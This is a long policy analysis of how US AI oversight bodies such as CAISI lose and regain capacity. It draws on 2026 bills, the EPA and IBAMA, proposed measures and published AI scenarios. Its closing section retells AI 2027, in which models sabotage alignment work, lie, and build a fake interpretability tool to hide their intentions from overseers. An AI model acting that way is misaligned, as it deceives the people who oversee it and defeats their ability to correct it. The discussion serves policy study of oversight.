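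The NSA also has a conflict of interest when it tests models' hacking ability. It protects American networks but spies on foreign ones, so it might want some of the flaws that a model finds to stay secret for longer than the public would. In 2014, NIST dropped a random-number generator from its draft guidance after press reports that the NSA had built a weakness into it. A testing body that doesn't gather intelligence would be easier to trust.

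| Event in 2026 | Coercive power | Technical capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No new power over developers | Probably higher for cyber tests, unknown for other risks | Lower, since the threshold and results can stay secret |
| June letter to Anthropic | Much higher, though courts may not uphold it | No direct change | Lower, with no outside review of the decision |
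| Anthropic's promises after the letter | No change | Higher | More dependent on the company |
| September accord | Slightly higher, through the mention of future laws | No government testers added | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force | No new legal power announced | None announced | Low, since it reports to the president |

These ratings are judgments, and the one for technical capacity under the executive order is the least certain. The NSA could have assigned ten people or two hundred to testing AI models. The public does not know whether the NSA's director has designated any model as covered, whether a developer has refused access, or whether a test has led a company to delay a release. It is also unclear whether the White House office that the centre's staff reportedly answer to has any connection with Clayton's group.

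The government could answer several of these questions without helping hackers. It could report each year how many models companies submitted, how many days of access the testers had and how many faults the companies repaired before release. The June letter would need a different kind of disclosure, because the dispute is about the order of events. A dated summary of the centre's tests of Fable 5 would show whether Lutnick had a finding when he signed it.

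## What limits the damage and how agencies recover

On 13 March 2025, two federal judges ordered the government to reinstate thousands of probationary employees it had dismissed the month before. Many agencies put the returning workers on paid leave instead of giving them their old duties. Within four weeks, the Supreme Court had suspended one order and an appeals court had suspended the other. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, then dismissed reinstated staff at its weather agency again.

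A court can order an agency to restore a job, back pay or money that the president withheld unlawfully, but it cannot make an evaluator leave the AI company she joined during the case or make up for tests that were missed. If a lawsuit takes fourteen months and a developer releases a major model every four months, three models will have been released before the judge rules.

A court also needs a law to enforce. The US centre has no founding statute, and since *Slaughter* most dismissed commissioners have little chance of getting their jobs back.

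Congress can provide money, pass laws and demand documents. Representative Khanna could not compel answers to his questions about the publication halt because he belonged to the minority. Democrats retake Congress in January 2027 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so members who could only write letters should then be able to issue subpoenas. A subpoena could uncover a written order to stop publishing, if one exists. But Congress cannot appoint the centre's director, and it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a presidential veto.

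### What companies can do

AI companies can lobby for an oversight body, lend it computers and keep showing it their models. According to ABC News, by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking about the missing reports, OpenAI had asked policymakers for more money and support for the US centre. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. A bill the office describes would have the centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

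Companies may also support more funding for a federal tester partly because it could come with one set of rules in place of several. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre and replaced the main AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). (The same document puts the centre's current budget at $15 million, while ABC News reported $10 million.) There is no evidence that a preference for a single set of rules was OpenAI's motive.

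### States, foreign institutes and private evaluators

California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. New York has a similar law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that these laws, unlike the June draft, cover models that deceive their developers to escape control. Disclosures under these laws can replace some of the information that a silenced federal centre no longer publishes. But under California's law, government testers don't examine unreleased models, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

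Foreign institutes have testers but usually need a company's permission to test its models. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can fine a company that refuses. This power covers models on the European market, so it might not extend to a model that an American company uses only internally.

Private evaluators can repeat many jailbreak and hacking tests, and demand for them is growing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The developers will presumably pay those auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Auditors also lack classified knowledge about weapons unless the government shares it, and they cannot stop a release.

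Outsiders could start some monitoring now without the developer's help. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might notice an AI system that had escaped human control. They list twelve kinds of evidence, including conversations that users share publicly and unexpected traffic to the cloud companies that run the models. However, much of the most useful evidence is in companies' private logs, and they conclude that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They want steady funding from outside the industry, and they want government institutes to act as a bridge to the private data, which a hollowed-out institute would do poorly.

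### The bills of 2026

A new statute could repair some of these weaknesses by guaranteeing an oversight body's funding, giving its head a fixed term and protection from removal, and requiring it to publish its findings.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the clearest attempt to give the US centre a legal basis. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would also establish the centre, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions a third bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, whose text went into the June draft.

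The other major bills would create a regulator. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill dropped the centre and gave its work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the bill created this position in a single line of its definitions. The official would have had 180 days to write most of the rules, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers. To address the problem of agreeable auditors, the bill would have had Congress's own auditors report each year on whether the firms that check AI developers were still independent of those developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined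 the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model. The act would also include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

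| Bill | Latest known status | Guaranteed funding | Fixed term | Protection from removal | Duty to publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Committee text, June 2026 | No; authorises $20 million a year | No | No | No; the director "may" publish |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending in committee; revised since | No | No | No | Public register of large developers |
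| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December 2026 | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | None described | None described | None described | Transparency duties for companies |

The entries for MONITOR and SAFE AI are based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and the SAFE AI entry also uses the sponsors' summary. The bills' detailed clauses could add protections that neither source mentions, and sponsors can still change a draft. None of the three regulatory bills had become law by early December. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

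An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money. If Congress authorises $20 million but appropriates $8 million, the centre gets $8 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also expire after five years, so its supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

Under the same bill, the reported publication halt of June 2026 would not have violated any duty to publish. The director could keep every evaluation private, and nobody could release a company's information without its consent. The bill has some useful protections, though. It would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 experts well above normal government rates, and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The secretary would also have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget and any shortage of skilled staff, which would make it harder to hide a loss of funding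 or expertise.

Fixed terms and protection from removal would be hard to add to the other three. Each would give the Commerce Department the power to block a model, which after *Slaughter* probably rules out secure tenure. Congress could try separating the jobs, so that a protected body tests models and publishes the results, and a political appointee decides how to respond. SAFE AI would instead combine government evaluators with authority for the centre to limit how fast a company's models improve, so a president who disliked those limits would have more reason to control the evaluators.

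The legal default when an agency does nothing may matter as much as these four safeguards. In Talland, the imaginary country with an empty institute, a company could lawfully release its model once the thirty days ran out. Under a rule like MONITOR's, releasing a model without approval would be unlawful, so an empty office would delay every company's products and give the companies good reason to demand more staff. American drug companies accepted something similar in 1992, when they agreed to pay fees so that the Food and Drug Administration could hire more reviewers. The danger is that a government under pressure from waiting companies will approve models without testing them.

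Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If it became law in June 2027, the main rules would begin in December 2028, a month before the presidential term ends. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the standards or embedded evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981 to 1985

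The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recovered from an attempt to weaken it while the same president was still in office. Anne Gorsuch took charge in May 1981, after Ronald Reagan campaigned on reducing regulation. She abolished the agency's separate enforcement office and reorganised its lawyers several times. The operating budget, which excludes construction grants and the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, fell from about $1.35 billion in fiscal year 1981 to about $1.04 billion in 1983.

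The Democratic majority in the House demanded documents about Superfund. Gorsuch withheld them on Reagan's instructions, and the House held her in contempt in December 1982. She resigned in March 1983. The head of Superfund, Rita Lavelle, later went to prison for lying to Congress.

Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the agency's first administrator in 1970, and let him choose his own senior team. Ruckelshaus promised to run the agency "in a fishbowl" and told senior officials to make their appointment calendars public. The agency's records show how quickly enforcement changed:

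| Fiscal year | Staff | Civil cases sent to the Justice Department | Administrative enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13,078 | 210 | 901 |
| 1982 | 11,402 | 112 | 864 |
| 1983 | 10,832 | 165 | 1,848 |
| 1984 | 11,420 | 251 | 3,124 |
| 1985 | 12,410 | 276 | 2,609 |

In 1984 the EPA sent 20 percent more cases to the Justice Department than in 1980, with 13 percent fewer staff. The remaining lawyers and inspectors could evidently do much more once their leaders wanted cases. The agency's staff did not exceed its 1980 size until 1987. Its operating budget rose to more than $1.1 billion in 1984, still below the 1981 level even before adjusting for inflation.

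The figures probably overstate Ruckelshaus's effect a little. Cases had started to rise before he arrived, when Gorsuch was under pressure from Congress, and an agency that wants a higher count can choose easier cases. He was not satisfied either. In January 1984 he told his enforcement staff that he had expected to find tigers waiting to be let loose, and now wondered whether he had pussycats.

Congress took longer to trust the agency again. In 1984 it passed a hazardous waste law with many deadlines. If the EPA failed to write certain rules in time, bans on dumping the waste would take effect automatically. The law gave industry a reason to want a functioning agency, much as MONITOR's approval rule might.

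### IBAMA, 2018 to 2025

IBAMA, Brazil's federal environmental agency, fines people who clear forest illegally and can seize or destroy their equipment. It was already shrinking when Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. It had 1,311 enforcement agents in 2010, 780 in 2018 and 591 in 2019.

In one day, Bolsonaro's environment minister, Ricardo Salles, dismissed 21 of the 27 state superintendents at IBAMA, Brazil's environmental agency. A 2019 decree required a conciliation hearing before a fine could proceed, but the government held hardly any hearings, so most new fines stalled. In April 2020 the government removed IBAMA's enforcement chiefs shortly after an operation against illegal miners on Indigenous land.

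The agency also left money unspent. The Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, calculated that IBAMA had R$219 million for enforcement in 2021 and spent R$88 million, or about 40 percent. Under earlier governments it had normally spent between 86 and 92 percent. A scenario writer who looked only at the approved budget would miss this.

| | Before Bolsonaro | Under Bolsonaro | After 2023 |
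|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agents | 780 in 2018 | 591 in 2019 | Examinations in 2025 for 460 new posts of all kinds |
| Enforcement money | About nine-tenths of the budget spent | About 40 percent spent in 2021 | R$826 million grant approved in 2025, over several years |
| Notices for forest offences in the Amazon | Earlier average | About 40 percent lower in 2021 | In 2023, roughly twice the 2019–2022 average |
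| Amazon deforestation, year to July | 7,536 km² in 2018 | 13,038 km² in 2021 | 5,796 km² in 2025 |

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ended the compulsory conciliation hearings on 1 January 2023, his first day in office. He also restarted the Amazon Fund, which held mainly Norwegian and German money and had been frozen under Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court had ordered the fund's revival two months earlier, so a court did help restore money in this case. The fund later paid for the R$826 million grant.

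The agents' orders changed much faster than their number. Compared with the same months a year earlier, satellite alerts of Amazon clearing rose by 54 percent in the last five months of 2022 and fell by 42 percent in the first seven months of 2023. IBAMA could not have recruited and trained a new workforce in that time, so any part it played in the fall came mostly from people it already employed.

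### How much of the fall was IBAMA's doing?

Annual deforestation halved between 2022 and 2025, but IBAMA was not responsible for all of the decline. Clearing had already dropped by 11 percent in 2022, under Bolsonaro. Cattle prices fell in 2023, which made new pasture less profitable. Banks and foreign buyers were also pressuring farmers, and some landowners may have stopped clearing because they expected the new government to punish them.

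The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because inspectors go where clearing is worst, so inspections can appear to cause deforestation. The economists Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha got around this by using cloud cover. IBAMA relies on satellite alerts, and the satellites of the time could not detect clearing under cloud. Unusually cloudy municipalities therefore received fewer inspections for a reason that had little to do with how much their farmers wanted to clear. After adjusting for rainfall and other differences, the economists found that a 50% increase in enforcement cut deforestation by about a quarter. Their data come from before Bolsonaro's presidency, so they support the claim that IBAMA can make a large difference but don't show how much it made in 2023.

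Two later events point to other causes. In a pay dispute, IBAMA's staff suspended most fieldwork for much of the first half of 2024 and issued far fewer fines, yet Amazon deforestation fell by more than a quarter in the year to July 2024. People may have stayed cautious for a while because they remembered the previous year's raids. In the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon, deforestation rose by 3 percent in the year to July 2023, even though IBAMA enforces federal law there too. Landowners there can legally clear much more of their property, and state governments issue most of the permits. IBAMA's recovery therefore mattered most where people were breaking a law it could enforce.

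A recovered agency also could not bring back the forest. Between August 2018 and July 2022, Brazil lost about 45,600 square kilometres of Amazon forest. That is roughly 15,500 more than the approximately 30,100 it would have lost at the 2018 rate, an excess about half the size of Belgium.

### Which conditions AI oversight shares

The quickest gains at both agencies came from new instructions to existing staff. A commerce secretary could likewise lift a publication halt at the US centre or restore its work on discrimination in an afternoon. The centre is so small that doubling its budget would cost almost nothing by federal standards. From January, an opposition Congress will ask questions on its behalf, as an opposition House did for the EPA.

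Staff are a bigger problem. Brazilian civil servants who pass a competitive examination and a three-year trial period are very hard to dismiss, so many of the agents whom Bolsonaro's officials had sidelined were still there in 2023. American AI evaluators have weaker job protection and much better outside offers. A new director might order testing to resume and find that the people who knew how to do it had left. In the staffing model, it took almost five years to recover from one bad year.

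The EPA and IBAMA also had laws restricting what polluters and loggers could do, so a new leader could pursue offences immediately. The US centre has voluntary agreements with developers instead. If developers had grown used to working without it, its new director would first have to persuade them to come back.

While Brazil's environmental enforcement agency, IBAMA, was weak, voters, foreign donors and judges could still follow the damage to the forest because the national space institute, INPE, published satellite measurements of deforestation. INPE kept publishing even though Bolsonaro disputed its figures and his government dismissed its director, Ricardo Galvão, in August 2019. Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable view of their unreleased models.

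Expertise also goes out of date much faster in AI. An inspector who could recognise illegal clearing in 2018 could still do so in 2023, but if an evaluator returned to the US centre after four years away, her old tests would be far too easy for the latest models. She would have to build new ones before she could report anything.

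## Measuring what an oversight body can still do

IBAMA left about 60 percent of its approved enforcement budget unspent in 2021, although the approved amount had looked adequate. A single number can be just as misleading about an AI institute, so a scenario writer who wants to detect hollowing out needs several measures and must know what each one misses.

### Five measures

| Measure | Data source | Delay | How it can mislead |
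|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Statutes, executive orders and departmental announcements | Days | A legal duty can outlast the people who performed it |
| Technical staff | Federal workforce records and budgets | Months | Figures for a parent agency hide a small office |
| Model access | Testing agreements and the methods sections of reports | Weeks, or never | An agreement does not show which version testers received or for how long |
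| Independence | Vacancies, press reports and V-Dem's expert ratings | A day for vacancies, up to 15 months for V-Dem | A permanent director may be more obedient than an acting one |
| Public output | Dates and subjects of published evaluations | Usually weeks after a model's release | Silence can mean a ban, a lack of staff or confidential work |

Formal authority is the easiest to measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) scores the official AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, ties each score to the provision that supports it, and records where evidence is missing. But it covers only written policy, so Talland, the imaginary country with an empty institute, could score as well as Corvia if its strategy documents promised enough staff.

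The Office of Personnel Management publishes counts of federal employees by agency and occupation. The counts cover NIST as a whole, which is so large that they would barely change if the US centre there lost half its testers. They can also lag, because someone who accepted the 2025 buyout could stay on the payroll until September, months after she had stopped working. When there is no headcount, a budget gives a rough upper limit on staff, but it doesn't show how many people can run a biological test.

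The details of a report sometimes show what access the testers had. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models in July 2026, they tested the American models with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. At least one of the two institutes therefore still had special access six weeks after the reported order to stop publishing. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests the institutes could run on it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

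### V-Dem's ratings and other signs of independence

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to rate its institutions every year. One relevant indicator measures whether public officials are rigorous and impartial, meaning that they follow the law and treat like cases alike. Another measures how far hiring, firing and promotion in the state administration depend on personal and political connections instead of skills and merit. It covers actual practice, regardless of what the law requires.

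Experts answer both questions on a five-step scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine their answers and, as Rost notes, to measure how much the experts disagree. This matters because a small fall in a country's score may be well within the margin of error.

These indicators are more useful for describing a country's political path than for judging an AI institute. The impartiality question concerns officials who handle ordinary people's cases, such as tax inspectors, and barely covers people who test AI models. The appointments question covers the whole administration, so an office of a few dozen people could fill every post with campaign workers without affecting the score. V-Dem usually publishes each year's data the following March, so the removal of Collin Burns in April 2026 could first affect the scores published in March 2027.

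Vacancies become public much faster. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) named both the departing director and his stand-in on 21 July, a day after the resignation became known. But a vacancy is only indirect evidence about independence, since a career scientist filling in may resist pressure better than a permanent director the minister chose for loyalty.

The time between finishing an evaluation and publishing it may be a better sign. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, and NIST released it nine days later. If an institute published flattering results within nine days but took three months to publish embarrassing ones, outsiders would have good reason to suspect interference. They would need completion dates for every evaluation, though, including any that officials never released.

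### Counting publications

The US centre's assessments of Chinese models are easy to count:

| Published | Subject | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | First under the CAISI name |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 73 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 140 |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 77 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the British institute | 6 |
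| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 56 |

The centre's longest gap between assessments came before officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. By 5 December 2026, 79 days had passed since the GLM-5.3 assessment, which is not an unusual gap for the centre.

Even this simple count can be wrong. The Kimi K2 Thinking assessment is on NIST's website but seems to be missing from NIST's list of the centre's news. A researcher who relied on that list would find five assessments instead of six, with a gap of 213 days between the first two. If they had decided in advance that 150 days without a report meant a shutdown, they would have raised a false alarm.

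Some of the centre's work also appears under other names. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. Readers could also give the centre too much credit for the guidance on AI incidents from the same month, because NIST, NSA and CISA are joint authors and it is unclear how much of the work the centre's own staff did.

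A count of publications should therefore record what kind each one is. A draft on how to measure uplift, like the one NIST opened for comment in November, shows that the centre still employs people who understand testing, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether a particular model is safe to buy.

### Why an average hides a broken link

It is tempting to combine the measures into one score, but a public warning about a dangerous model depends on a chain of events. The testers have to get the model, detect the danger and publish the result. Suppose that the chance of access is 0.9, the chance of detection once they have access is 0.8, and the chance of publication once they have detected the danger is 0.9. The chance of a public warning is then:

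0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

Now suppose officials restrict publication and the last figure falls to 0.1:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072

The chance that the government learns of the danger is still 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, because publication comes afterwards. Officials could truthfully say testing was as good as ever, even though the public's chance of a warning had fallen by 89 percent.

Averaging the three figures would make the change look much milder, since the mean falls by less than a third, from 0.87 to 0.60. An institute that scored 0.6 on every step would have the same average, but its chance of producing a public warning would be 0.216, three times as high.

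The calculation also shows that improving publication would help more than improving detection. With the chance of publication at 0.1, perfect detection would raise the chance of a warning only from 0.072 to 0.09. Raising the chance of publication to 0.5, with detection unchanged, would raise the chance of a warning to 0.36.

The publication figure has to be the chance that an institute would publish an alarming result, because an institute that releases most of its reports may still withhold the alarming ones.

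A foreign institute might also warn the public about the same model. If it had an independent 0.3 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one warning would rise from 0.072 to 1 − (0.928 × 0.7), or about 0.35. That estimate is probably too high, because a company that refused access to one institute might also refuse the other.

Nobody outside the government can put real numbers into this chain for the US centre, because they would need to know how many dangerous models it had seen and how many it had missed. Rating each measure separately is therefore more honest than inventing a probability.

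### The US centre at four dates

Rost rates oversight arrangements on six dimensions and treats a failure on one as a specific deficiency, even when the other five are sound. The ratings below follow the same principle, with three levels:

- *Formal authority* is high if a statute lets the body demand a model, medium if a statute requires it to test models that companies offer, and low if it rests on executive decisions.
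- *Model access* is high if most leading American developers submit unreleased models, medium if one or two do, and low if testers see only what the public sees.
- *Independence* is high if the law protects the body's head and its right to publish. It is medium without those protections, and low if there are also credible reports of political interference with its leaders or findings.
- *Public output* is high if the body has published a full evaluation of a leading American model in the past six months, medium if it has published full evaluations only of foreign models, and low if it has published neither.

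Technical staff would be a simple count of people who can run tests, but no public count exists for any of the four dates.

| Measure | Late 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Technical staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, with departures reported |
| Model access | Medium | Medium | High | Probably high |
| Independence | Medium | Medium | Medium, or low if Burns's removal was political | Low, if unnamed sources are right |
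| Public output | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The centre had little formal authority throughout, but the source of that authority changed. In 2024 NIST traced the institute's creation to Biden's executive order. By July 2025 the centre depended on instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems among those instructions. By November 2026 the NSA's director was also responsible for deciding which models were capable enough for the new cyber tests. A writer who tracked only the centre's legal powers would have seen almost no change in two years, because it had so little authority to begin with.

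Access improved in May 2026, when three more companies signed agreements. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The rating for November is less certain. NIST says that leading companies still submit models before release, but it has not published an updated count. The White House has withheld key documents on the new cyber tests, according to The Information, so outsiders don't know whether some unreleased models now go to the NSA instead of the centre.

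The low rating for output in July 2025 is the most surprising. NIST's list shows no full evaluation of a model between the joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and the first DeepSeek report in September 2025. That gap of about nine months was longer than any since the June 2026 instruction. But the centre publishes only a handful of its evaluations, so it may have carried out others during that time.

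The rating for November 2026 is medium because of the three assessments of Chinese models since June. The rating would be the same whether detailed reports named American models for comparison or left them out, so it does not reflect part of what the public lost.

Some of these ratings, including the one for independence in May 2026, are borderline. Rost, who rated his cases alone, warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree about such cases. Two people should therefore score independence for that month separately, then compare their reasons. Additional scorers would not help with staff numbers, which the centre would have to publish.

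### The predictions of February 2025

On 20 February 2025, a day after the first reports of planned cuts at NIST, Meyer wrote in *Fortune* that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for". Later in the article he wrote more cautiously that the cuts "may prove fatal". Critics he quoted made conditional predictions. Jason Green-Lowe, for example, said the cuts, "if confirmed", would severely damage the government's ability to study AI risks.

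Whether the bolder prediction was right depends on what "done for" meant:

| Possible meaning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The government will close the institute and end its testing by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| The name "AI Safety Institute" will disappear by the end of 2025 | Right |
| The institute will lose more than half its technical staff | Unknown |
| The institute will stop working on discrimination and content labelling | Mostly right, judging by its written duties |

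The prediction was wrong because it treated a reported plan as if the government had already carried it out. The conditional predictions remain untested, because most of the planned dismissals never happened.

The dismissals at NIST came to about 15 percent of the reported plan, but the losses at CISA came to about 77 percent. These two cases don't show that reports of planned cuts are usually exaggerated. A forecaster with only these cases to go on should have allowed for anything from a minor loss to a severe one.

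A useful forecasting question about the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 would have specified a name, a function or a number of staff. If the question had been only whether the institute would survive, forecasters would have argued in June about whether CAISI was the same institute.

### Four questions for 2027 and 2028

In the questions below, "the centre" means CAISI or any federal office that takes over its testing of AI models, whatever its name. If the government closes the centre without a successor, every question still open resolves as no. Only information public by the deadline counts.

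| Question | Deadline | Rule for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will the centre publish an evaluation of an American model during 2027? | 31 December 2027 | The report's main subject is an American model, which it names, and it gives at least one numerical test result. Joint reports with other governments count. American models that appear only for comparison do not. |
| Will the centre have a permanent director? | 31 December 2027 | The Commerce Department or NIST has named a director without the words "acting" or "interim". That person has served for at least six months and does not also run NIST. |
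| Will Congress provide at least $20 million for the centre in fiscal year 2028? | 31 March 2028 | An enacted spending law, or the official statement explaining it, gives the centre at least that amount by name. An authorisation or a lump sum for NIST does not count. |
| Will at least five American developers still give the centre unreleased models? | 30 November 2028 | For each of the five, the centre or the developer has publicly confirmed that the centre received at least one model before its general release during the previous twelve months. Silence counts as no. |

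Forecasters can grade their answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast for an event that did not happen would score 0.81, and a 50 percent forecast would score 0.25 either way.

The answers will be most informative when read together. If the centre gets its money, its director and its models but publishes nothing about an American model, the problem is probably at the publication stage. If it publishes nothing and has no money, nobody will be able to tell whether officials blocked a report or there was nobody to write one. The access question has a similar limit, because companies might keep submitting models without saying so publicly. The question would then resolve as no even though the testers were as busy as before.

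## How published AI scenarios treat oversight capacity

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, refers to the US centre as the AI Safety Institute because it came out in April 2025, two months before the institute became CAISI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain presents its newest model, Agent-2, to officials from the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the institute in February 2027. The officials are most interested in the model's hacking ability. The institute does not test anything or advise anyone, and it does not reappear before the plot splits into two endings.

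Four questions help in comparing this scenario with others. Does each scenario distinguish an oversight body's legal powers from its capacity? Can oversight weaken while the law stays the same? Do a country's politics and its oversight capacity change together? Who learns of a dangerous model, and can they act?

### AI 2027 and its two endings

OpenBrain briefs the government because the executive branch is practically the only actor that could stop it. No law requires the briefing.

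In AI 2027, oversight weakens in May 2027 without any change in the law. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outside customers. It keeps its best models inside the company, so the institute learns nothing about them and OpenBrain does not break the agreement. Something similar could happen to the US centre, whose 2024 agreements described access before and after public release, because a company might never release its most dangerous model.

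In the same month, a Pentagon contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees who sympathise with AI safety, the last group for fear that they would leak. This treatment of staff at a private company is the closest the story comes to a purge.

In July, outside evaluators get a week to test a smaller model, Agent-3-mini. One of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs in making them. OpenBrain releases the model anyway; it is hard to jailbreak, and the company keeps the weights on its own servers.

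In September, an older model called Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to monitor the newer Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks (research on making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals). That suggests Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. OpenBrain's alignment researchers then circulate a memo about their concerns. Congress and the public find out in October, when a whistleblower leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. The White House then amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

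The endings diverge at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse either result.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee has the power to stop the project but no reliable way to learn that it should. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would lead it to stop. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for inspecting a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless.

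In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. The vote to slow down works only because people who can use the extra time arrive within weeks, whereas CISA's recruits waited months to start work. A rich company can hire faster than a government, but it still has to find experts, and a well-staffed public institute would be an obvious place to look.

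Neither version of the committee is independent, since the company's leaders help to judge their own product.

### The British government's scenarios

In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, an updated set of five scenarios, with help from the UK's AI Security Institute. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It does not score oversight capacity, and no national testing body appears in any of the scenarios.

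| Scenario | Capability | Security | Global cooperation | What the story says about checking AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | A few new jobs in auditing AI |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | Open models allow more thorough evaluation but are harder to monitor |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Allies share safety standards, but compliance is hard to confirm |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Developers can partly verify their models' reasoning |
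| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | A leaked memo raises the alarm, and people in charge dismiss it |

The omission is partly deliberate, because GO-Science leaves out all British policy interventions so that departments can use the stories to test their own policies. That explains why the British institute is missing from scenarios it helped to write, but not why an American one is missing, since the stories do describe US government actions. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies merge into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. The story could have mentioned whether that partnership still let independent testers in.

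The security score measures results, such as whether AI systems behave as intended and how much harm criminals do with them. It therefore can't distinguish a country with excellent testers from one whose companies happen to have built safe models. Both might score 4 in 2030, but only the first would be likely to notice if the next model were different. (The earlier edition called this uncertainty "Safety". GO-Science renamed it "Security", as Britain had done with its institute.)

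The five scenarios have no score for domestic politics either. Populist parties campaign against AI in two of them, but none describes a government that weakens its own experts. GO-Science does acknowledge that outcomes depend on "governance, incentives and institutional capacity".

*Take-Off* also closely resembles *AI 2027*. In both, a memo leaks, fear of losing a race overrides the warning, and America's intelligence allies get only limited access. So any similarity in how they treat oversight is weak evidence that two groups of experts reached the same view independently.

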